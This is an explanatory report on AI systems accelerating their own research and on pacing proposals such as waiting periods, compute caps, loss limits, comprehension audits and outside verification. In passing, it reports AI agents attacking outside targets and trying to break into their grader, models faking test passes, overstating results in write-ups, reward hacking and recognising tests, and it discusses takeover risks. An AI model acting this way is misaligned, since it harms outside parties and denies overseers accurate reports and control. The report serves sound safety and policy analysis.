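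A model used inside the company can change the code that trains its successor, which a customer misusing a public model cannot do. Suppose the internal model has learned to make failed tests look like passes, and it then writes the checks for its successor's training environments. The successor could pick up the same fault, and if anyone noticed, the company would have to retrain it.

Internal use can also expand in stages. A company can confine a new model to sealed tests, then let a few closely monitored employees use it, then open it to all staff for ordinary work, and only then apply it to research on stronger models. Anthropic recently postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

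### The recursive self-improvement argument

Companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other extreme, a model could design and train its successor without human involvement, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible. The argument that this process could run out of control rests on four disputed premises.

One premise is that AI can do most of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The main objection is that the remaining work, choosing which problems to pursue, matters most. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also tested models on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Its best model from November 2025 suggested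 a better next step than the researcher in 51 percent of cases, and its best model from April 2026 did so in 64 percent. Because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had erred, the result is evidence that models are improving, but not that they match researchers.

The argument also assumes that faster research work produces better models sooner, but much of the work is waiting. If a project takes five days of coding, three days of waiting for experiments and two days of deciding what to try, AI that makes the coding 12 times as fast shortens the project from 10 days to 5.4, so the team moves only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's research staff estimated in March that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain would be worth as much to the company as having its staff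 do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed, and that a gain of that size is very unlikely.

The third premise is that each generation of models speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvement. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to build, each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each further generation takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before. The next two generations will take 9.6 and 7.7 months. If each takes 1.8 times as much work instead, they will take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows even though AI does more of the research. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow progress. Nobody has good estimates of how much each model speeds up research or how much more work each generation takes. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that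 an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance.

The argument also depends on people losing the ability to correct what the models do. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, quoted by The Decoder, rare misalignment could compound over generations, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The usual objection is that AI can also speed up safety research. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in supervising strong models with weaker ones. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers working for about a week. But their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

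### How far automation has gone

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

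The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

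Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks. An outsider would need this information to judge whether acceleration will continue. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

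The gap between public and private evidence has mattered for a real threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company considered a larger speedup plausible in the unredacted version that METR read, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". When so much depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2,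 the company should not decide alone whether it has crossed the threshold.

Staff surveys are not enough to decide whether a new model may help build the next one. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small survey, counting a missing answer as a "no", and overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

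In September, Anthropic proposed three measures that every frontier company could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. On the first measure, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August and led 26 percent, a figure also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

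The oversight measure covers Anthropic's ability to monitor its agents and intervene. Any count of interventions is hard to interpret. Anthropic says its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, and treats this as a sign that the code works, but the rate would also fall if staff had stopped looking closely. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has admitted that he barely looks at raw code any more. Neither company has said what value of any of these measures would make it slow down.

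Results are much less dramatic on tests of independent invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task. In autonomous research runs by the AI company Prime Intellect, some models chose and ran experiments far better than others, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

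These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. METR estimated the speed of a whole company in which people still choose what to try, while Epoch AI tested whether a model could find a new idea alone. In the ten-day project above, the team nearly doubled its speed although the model contributed no ideas. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. A company can therefore double its pace without full self-improvement, and its progress may be fast even if its model scores low on Epoch AI's test. The models in that test also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a manager who relied on those reports would have thought research was more automated than it was.

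### What a waiting period would forbid

A waiting period is a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build stronger ones. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic adopted a short waiting period as an experiment in November 2026, and Amodei proposed a longer one for federal law.

| | Anthropic's promise | Amodei's proposal for law |
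|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days, possibly longer later | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models covered | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Forbidden use | Anthropic's own research to improve future models | Any use to improve future frontier models |
| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified government agency |

Anthropic's 14 days begin "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. "After training" could mean the end of pretraining or the end of reinforcement learning weeks later. Read literally, the promise also does not cover using a checkpoint for research while training continues.

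An inspector could enforce a more exact rule:

- The clock starts separately for each saved copy of the weights, on the day the developer stops training that copy.
- Before the clock runs out, nobody may use the copy to write training code, plan or run capability experiments, or produce or score training data for another model. Testing, safety research and security repairs may go ahead.
- Any further training creates a new copy with a new clock. The agency can waive the wait for a small repair if tests find no gain in capability.

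Even this rule is unclear in some cases, because research that makes a model more reliable on long tasks improves both its safety and its capability. The company would also have to record which version worked on which project, and keep an older version running for research that the newer one is not allowed to do.

### A model retrained every month

The start date matters most when a company keeps improving the same model. Suppose pretraining ends on day 0 and the company then continues training the model with reinforcement learning, finishing a new version every 30 days until it completes version 6 on day 180. The table shows the first day researchers could use version 6 to work on future models.

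| When the clock starts | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| End of each version's training | Day 194 | Day 240 |
| Latest change to any version, with one clock for all | Day 194 | Never, while monthly training continues |

If the 60-day waiting period starts at the end of pretraining, it ends long before version 6 exists, and the rule delays nothing. If each version has its own waiting period, researchers stay two versions behind. If a single waiting period restarts with every change, the rule becomes a ban that the company could lift only by leaving the model unchanged for two months, even if it had found a fault that needed fixing.

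Limiting the rule to "significantly" more capable models creates another gap. Frontier models have lately gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 1.25 a month. If a significant gain means 3 points over the previous version, a company that produces a new version every month at that rate could gain 15 points in a year without ever having to wait. If the gain is measured from the last version that completed a wait, the third monthly version would trigger a wait. A law therefore has to specify the baseline as well as the size of the gain.

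### How much time a wait buys

Even a well-drafted wait delays progress less than its critics would like, because research continues with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström gets 84 days for the shorter wait by assuming six more model generations and no progress during each pause, and still considers the promise hopelessly inadequate.

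A wait has more effect when new generations arrive more often. If one arrives every 12 months, a 60-day wait removes about 16 percent of the time in which each model could help build its successor. If one arrives every 60 days, the same wait removes all of that time, while a 14-day wait removes only 23 percent. In the situation Amodei fears most, the 60-day wait could therefore stop a model from contributing directly to its successor, although older models could still contribute.

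The wait also gives the company time to check the new model. If a full set of tests takes ten days, as in the earlier example, a 14-day wait leaves four days to study the results and decide what to do. Sixty days would leave time to fix problems, run a second round of tests and get an outside review. But the wait ends whether or not anyone has done this work, so before research use begins, the company should also have to show that it has finished the tests.

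Anthropic says it may lengthen its 14-day wait before a new model can help build the next one. Amodei wants longer waits to be mandatory for every company, and Häggström criticises Anthropic for refusing to adopt them alone. Waiting 14 days loses Anthropic little ground to competitors, so Anthropic will mostly learn from the experiment how to keep a new model out of research that already uses AI almost everywhere.

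### Making people explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different condition, under which development continues only if the people responsible understand what they have already built. In their comprehension audits, an independent auditor selects a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training recipe. The contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it.

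The auditor studies the contribution and then questions the team, which is not allowed to use AI during the meeting. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process that produced it. It must also know the main findings and their analysis well. It does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. No single person has to know everything, but each key aspect needs at least one responsible person who understands it.

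If the team fails, it stops developing that contribution and holds back any release that depends on it until the team fixes the failure. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release work and must roll back affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal.

Auditing a sample limits the burden, but it detects widespread ignorance more reliably than rare lapses. Suppose a company produces 200 contributions a month and auditors examine 10. If nobody understands 20 percent of the contributions, the auditors have about an 89 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If the share is 2 percent, the chance is about 18 percent. Auditors should therefore examine the most consequential changes and sample the rest at random.

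There is some evidence for the problem that the audits address. Bodkin and colleagues found that code output in leading open-source AI projects had risen while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned without AI. The evidence that audits would help is more indirect. An older experiment found that people check automated work more carefully when they feel accountable for decisions. No frontier company has published a policy that makes development depend on audits of this kind.

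A team could pass an audit by cramming the night before, or understand a piece of code and still miss subtle sabotage in it. The audit also exempts the causes of model behaviour, which leaves out much of what makes advanced AI dangerous. It still has an advantage over a fixed wait because it becomes harder to pass as automation increases. If agents produce ten times as much work, the staff have ten times as much to understand.

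### Keeping the strongest models inside

A company that thinks a model is too dangerous for customers may still want to use it for research. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). This would keep the models away from criminals who might misuse them and rivals who might train their own models on the outputs.

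Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The developer would still have the model's full help in building a stronger one, while outside researchers could not study it and the public might not know it existed. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies can run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. Brinsa argues that oversight either happens or fails to happen between a model's internal use and its public disclosure. A developer should therefore tell the regulator when most employees get access to a model, a date that METR used in its assessment to place unreleased models on the timeline.

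Waiting periods could make secrecy more attractive. Anthropic's promise binds only Anthropic, so if the company released a model on day 3, a competitor could use it for research eleven days before Anthropic could. Anthropic would then have a reason to postpone the release until its own wait was over. A law that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage, but a regulator would find it hard to track how competitors used a public model.

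Whether internal use is acceptable depends on why release is unsafe. If the danger is that customers could ask for help with a biological weapon, a company may be able to use the model for coding under close supervision. If the danger is that the model could break out of its environment or hide what it has done, using it for research would give it access to the systems the company most needs to protect, so it should stay in sealed tests.

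## Limiting how fast companies advance

A company's safety research may fall behind even if the company assesses every training run, tests every checkpoint and waits before using each new model. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every four months, but the company needs six months to prepare the safeguards for each one. The safeguards will be two months late for the first generation, four months late for the second and a year late for the sixth.

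If every training run really had to wait for its safeguards, AI could not advance faster than those safeguards. Some people still want a separate limit on speed, partly because nobody can yet judge reliably whether the safeguards for a very capable model are good enough. Companies also keep finding better training methods while a run waits, so the run that eventually starts may produce a stronger model than the postponed run would have. Supporters call such limits pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability.

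### The calls of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

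Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies, including his own, must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

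He thinks the pause the 2023 letter demanded would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models give them plenty. But the first models worth studying are also the first that could do serious harm, so a slowdown timed this way begins with little margin for error.

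How fast AI is accelerating is open to dispute. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company therefore had a single speedup. Anthropic's may have come from its late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which case its progress might settle at the new rate and not keep accelerating. METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against that explanation. But even if progress stayed at twice the old rate, that would be a reason to limit its pace unless safety work had also doubled in speed.

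Critics have also complained that the idea of pacing AI is vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause because a government that paces AI chooses a speed and can raise it once security and institutions are ready. But he argues that nobody knows how this would work. In his view, this leads opponents to attack things supporters do not want and supporters to promise benefits that may never come.

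Lifland and colleagues had offered four options in August:

- a temporary halt to improving models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers;
- minimum shares of compute for serving customers (such as 70 percent) and for safety research whose code and results the company publishes (such as 25 percent), which would leave 5 percent for everything else;
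- a ban on using a model for AI research until some time after its training, perhaps nine months;
- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would judge.

They consider the risk limit the best of these if a government could run it competently, because it would let companies go faster whenever they had a strong safety case. Their example is a limit of less than 1 percent existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) per month. That would permit a risk of about 11 percent over a year, more than 1,000 times the 1 in 10,000 used earlier as an example of a tolerance. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but a regulator would have to choose an actual limit and then measure the risk against it.

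### Capping the compute that goes to research

Limits on inputs avoid the need to measure risk. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, convert the use of different chip types to a common unit, and sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The table shows the paper's example of a company with and without a 20 percent cap.

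| Use of compute | No cap | Cap of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, all other use | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so the limited share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Work for customers also counts if the company later trains on it, because otherwise a company could produce training data and classify it as work for customers.

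Dean and Larsen define capabilities research broadly, to include experiments, producing and filtering data, training itself, and the AI agents that help with any of these. If the agents did not count, a company could cut its experiments and use the chips to run thousands of AI researchers. Work that makes models both safer and more capable counts too. This closes a loophole, but it also means some of the most useful safety research would have to compete with other capabilities research for the 20 percent.

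Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the boundary is still hard to draw. They worry most that companies will put capability work in the wrong category or have it done on chips outside the count, because companies can do both without lying outright. The August proposal from Lifland and colleagues avoids some of this sorting by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company gains little from disguising a discovery as safety work if its rivals can soon read it.

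Disclosure would also help enforce other limits, since a company could break almost any rule by using chips that nobody had counted. Anthropic already publishes a snapshot of how it divides its compute, and says it expects the split would change if companies coordinated on pacing.

### How much a cap would delay

Larsen and Dean (2026), in the version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI) by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

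Such an estimate must assume how much research slows with fewer chips and how far away an intelligence explosion would otherwise be. Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 66 to 15 percent leaves less than a quarter of its research compute. If the speed of research varies with the square root of compute, it falls to 48 percent of its original level. An explosion that was 11 months away would then take 23 months, which is the estimated one-year delay. If speed varies only with the fourth root of compute, it falls to 69 percent, and the explosion would have to be 27 months away for the cap to delay it by a year. The estimate also assumes that every company close to the frontier obeys the cap. A US cap would not bind Chinese companies, although *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead in AI compute at nine to one.

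Researchers disagree about how much progress depends on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a simple model in which better algorithms come from experiments and experiments need compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, then cutting it to less than a quarter would eventually leave the company about 13 months behind in this model, because fourfold growth takes that long to make up the difference. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, but gives it little support because the model assumes there can't be an explosion driven by software alone, which is one of the main things a cap is supposed to delay.

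*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute that went into developing each one. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. Barnett still doubts that compute caps alone would slow innovation much.

His figures also suggest that a fixed percentage cap would weaken over time. If the compute needed for an innovation doubles each year while a company's total compute quadruples, a 15 percent share will be enough for twice as many innovations after a year. To keep the same effect, the cap would have to fall to 7.5 percent.

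### Loss and perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist prefers to limit a result of training. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To calculate the loss, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, take the negative natural logarithm of it, and average over all the tokens, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In symbols:

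loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −1.61. The loss is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.70, the perplexity is 2.0. Some sources call the loss log-perplexity.

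Pachocki chose this measure because predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. The better a model predicts a token, the fewer bits an ideal compressor needs to store it. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to about 1.01 bits per token. He thinks surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress in compression, regardless of how much of the research AI does.

A loss limit would also account for improvements in algorithms, because a better algorithm produces a lower loss. The compute thresholds in current law go out of date as algorithms improve.

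### A common limit

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as having a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and further limits would follow. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be and does not say that this range should be the first limit. He also expects that by then the main methods of auditing alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

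Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one, which gives a sense of how soon a limit might matter.

The later rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that METR should have considered the more mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a fairer rate would cover both the stall and the recovery. The two rates average about 0.059 a year from February 2024 to November 2026, and at that rate the fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about 20 months.

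The data are also thin, covering 13 models and a small set of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the figures may not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how OpenAI's models split text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. The small sample is a bigger problem for forecasting when a company will reach a limit than for applying that limit to the company's own models.

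Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at a loss of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, and people will disagree about how much delay it justifies.

The milestone for lifting the limit is just as uncertain. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, the limit would either last much longer than its supporters expect or end when companies under pressure accept weak evidence. Agreeing on the required evidence before anyone reaches the limit would at least make it easier to notice if companies accept less.

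### Why loss per token misleads

Companies split text into tokens differently, and this changes the loss per token even when two models predict equally well. Suppose the log probabilities of the tokens in a 1,000-word passage sum to −1,040 for both models. One company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80. The other splits it into 1,560 tokens, 20 percent more, and reports 0.67. The second company appears to have passed through the whole window from 0.70 to 0.68, while the first appears to be months away from it.

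Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, the other leading company. A simple limit per token would therefore restrict Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Davidmanheim objects that competitors should not have to explain why a proposed rule needs adjusting to be fair.

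To correct for this, the companies could divide the total loss by something that does not depend on the tokens, such as the text's length in bytes. If the passage takes up 6,000 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.173 per byte. The companies would also need to use the same text, because code is usually easier to predict than conversation. Larsen and colleagues think an independent party could easily prepare a shared set of texts. It would have to keep them secret, since a model that had trained on them would get a misleadingly low loss.

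### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but, in oaoage's summary, sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, companies can shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

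His examples are the OpenAI and Claude models compared earlier, which have similar losses but different capability scores. They support the first objection well. GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and o3 has a loss of about 0.902, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) supports the second objection. It proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on how confident the model is. In a choice between two tokens, a model that gives its first choice a probability of 70 percent and is right 70 percent of the time has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives its first choice 99 percent and is right 75 percent of the time has a loss of 1.16, although it is right more often. A company could therefore stay above a limit by making its pretrained model overconfident,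 then correct the overconfidence later in training.

Kaplan's third objection concerns incentives. If companies may not improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The reward hacking described earlier came from reinforcement learning. Companies could also find better training methods during the limit and use them as soon as it ended.

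The objections about reinforcement learning are strong if the limit covers only loss. Pachocki's wording includes other measurements, so it leaves room to add a limit on capability scores, which would have caught o3. But models may recognise the tests that produce those scores, whereas a company can measure pretraining loss before the model has learned to behave like an assistant.

Kaplan would rather track a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others. They would give a fuller picture than loss does, but so far no one has promised to stop at a specific number.

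### The AI Futures Project's qualified support

Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that it "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". They agree that the limit does not cover reinforcement learning, and think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. Such models could probably build stronger ones despite the limit.

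They also expect disputes over what counts as cheating. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, which would change what its ordinary loss means. Auditors could read the training code and data. They could also briefly train a model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden, but some changes might be hard to undo.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal because they think an incomplete standard is still useful. Once developers had a first limit, they could amend it to add limits on later training, and outsiders would probably notice the crudest cheating. The main risk is that a weak rule replaces a better one. Larsen and colleagues think this is less likely than the benefit of having any standard, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki's post does not specify who would judge it.

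Stein-Perlman thinks companies could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about, and that limiting models is the wrong approach because research would continue despite the limit. Davidmanheim answers that a pretrained model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a rule covering only pretraining is not enough.

### What a limit stores up

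Most ways of slowing AI leave an overhang, which is progress that a limit holds back and companies can make all at once when the limit ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute will cause faster progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades it and progress can then return largely to where it would have been.

Suppose a loss limit holds a company's best models at one level for 12 months, while algorithms improve sixfold and the number of chips grows fourfold. The first run after the limit will use 24 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. If that run takes three months, it will finish in month 15 with about the model the company would have had by then without the limit. A capability due in month 3 arrives a year late, but one due in month 14 arrives only a month late. Testers also have to assess a year's progress at once.

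In practice the company would probably fall somewhat short of this, because its researchers would have spent the year working with weaker models. Lifting the limit in stages would spread out the jump. Larsen and colleagues add that an overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before. Safety researchers would have had an extra year with models they could study. But thieves could steal the unused methods during that year and give them to someone who had not agreed to a limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore much prefer a loss limit that also restricted research on new pretraining algorithms.

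When a compute cap ends, a company can move its chips back to research, which in Dean and Larsen's example would more than triple its research compute overnight. But the company would have made fewer discoveries under the cap, and would still have to do the research it had missed. When a waiting period ends, the company already has a finished model that is stronger than the one its researchers have been using and can speed up their work immediately.

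### Caps, loss limits and waiting periods compared

| | Compute cap | Loss limit | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it begins to slow progress | As soon as companies move their chips | When a company reaches the limit | When the next model finishes training |
| How companies could game it | Put capability work in another category, or use chips outside the count | Distort the loss, or move effort to reinforcement learning | Split one large improvement into many small ones, or use checkpoints before the clock starts |
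| What they can use at once when it ends | Chips | Unused training methods | A stronger model |

Unlike a cap, which acts on every large developer at once, a loss limit stops only the company that reaches it, and its rivals can keep improving until they reach it too. The leader might be reluctant to agree to a loss limit for this reason, but the limit would also reduce the fear of being overtaken during the slowdown.

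The available estimates suggest that the cap would also cause the longest delay. Larsen and Dean expect a 15 percent cap to cause a year's delay, whereas Gould and Bostock calculated that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days. Both figures are rough, and they refer to slightly different events, one to an intelligence explosion and the other to the arrival of superintelligence. Neither team estimated the effect of a loss limit at 0.70. Because it is uncertain how quickly companies will reach that loss, the limit could start to delay them at any time from next year to 2031.

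Two of the same forecasters, elifland and romeo (2026), rate caps about as highly as waiting periods, or slightly higher, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* on LessWrong. They would combine the two if politics allowed, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has lasting benefits. For example, a long wait keeps the newest models from helping to train their successors, which they might otherwise sabotage or shape to their own ends. Each rule also partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. A company that evades the cap by misclassifying research still cannot use its newest model for that research, and a company that keeps using an older model during the wait has fewer chips to run it on.

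Loss would be more useful as a warning alongside these limits than as the main restraint. Companies already measure it, and it falls when algorithms improve, whereas a compute count would miss those improvements. Developers could agree to a new round of outside tests each time loss drops by, for instance, 0.02. An error of a few months in the forecast, or a modest amount of cheating, would then be much less serious than if everything depended on a single limit of 0.70.

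California's SB 27 combines the other two limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that from April 2027 it would restrict both the share of compute companies can use for frontier research and their internal use of new models. The waiting period for internal use would start at the last change to a model's weights, so a company that retrained the same model every month could not count the time since pretraining ended. During the wait, the company could still train and test the model, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security.

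## Checking from outside that the company does what it says

To enforce a law like SB 27, someone outside the company would have to know how it had used its chips and on what day its staff first ran a new model, but the company holds almost all of that information. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that this secrecy leaves safety to be verified by the companies themselves and by evaluators they hire to test the final product.

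Testing the final product comes too late to catch some problems. The testing group Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that it could not have caught the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testers also cannot learn from a finished model whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. Outsiders would need other evidence to check the claims that matter most.

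| What the company says | Evidence an outsider could ask for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research took 15 percent of our compute | Logs of every job, compared with chip purchases and electricity use | Chips missing from the records, or jobs in the wrong category |
| No checkpoint passed the danger limit | Full transcripts, settings and scores for every checkpoint, plus a few tests of the outsider's own | Weak testing, or a model that recognised the tests |
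| A monitor watches every reinforcement learning run | A list of runs to match against the monitor's logs, and staged misbehaviour that should set off an alarm | A run missing from the list, or a kind of misbehaviour nobody staged |
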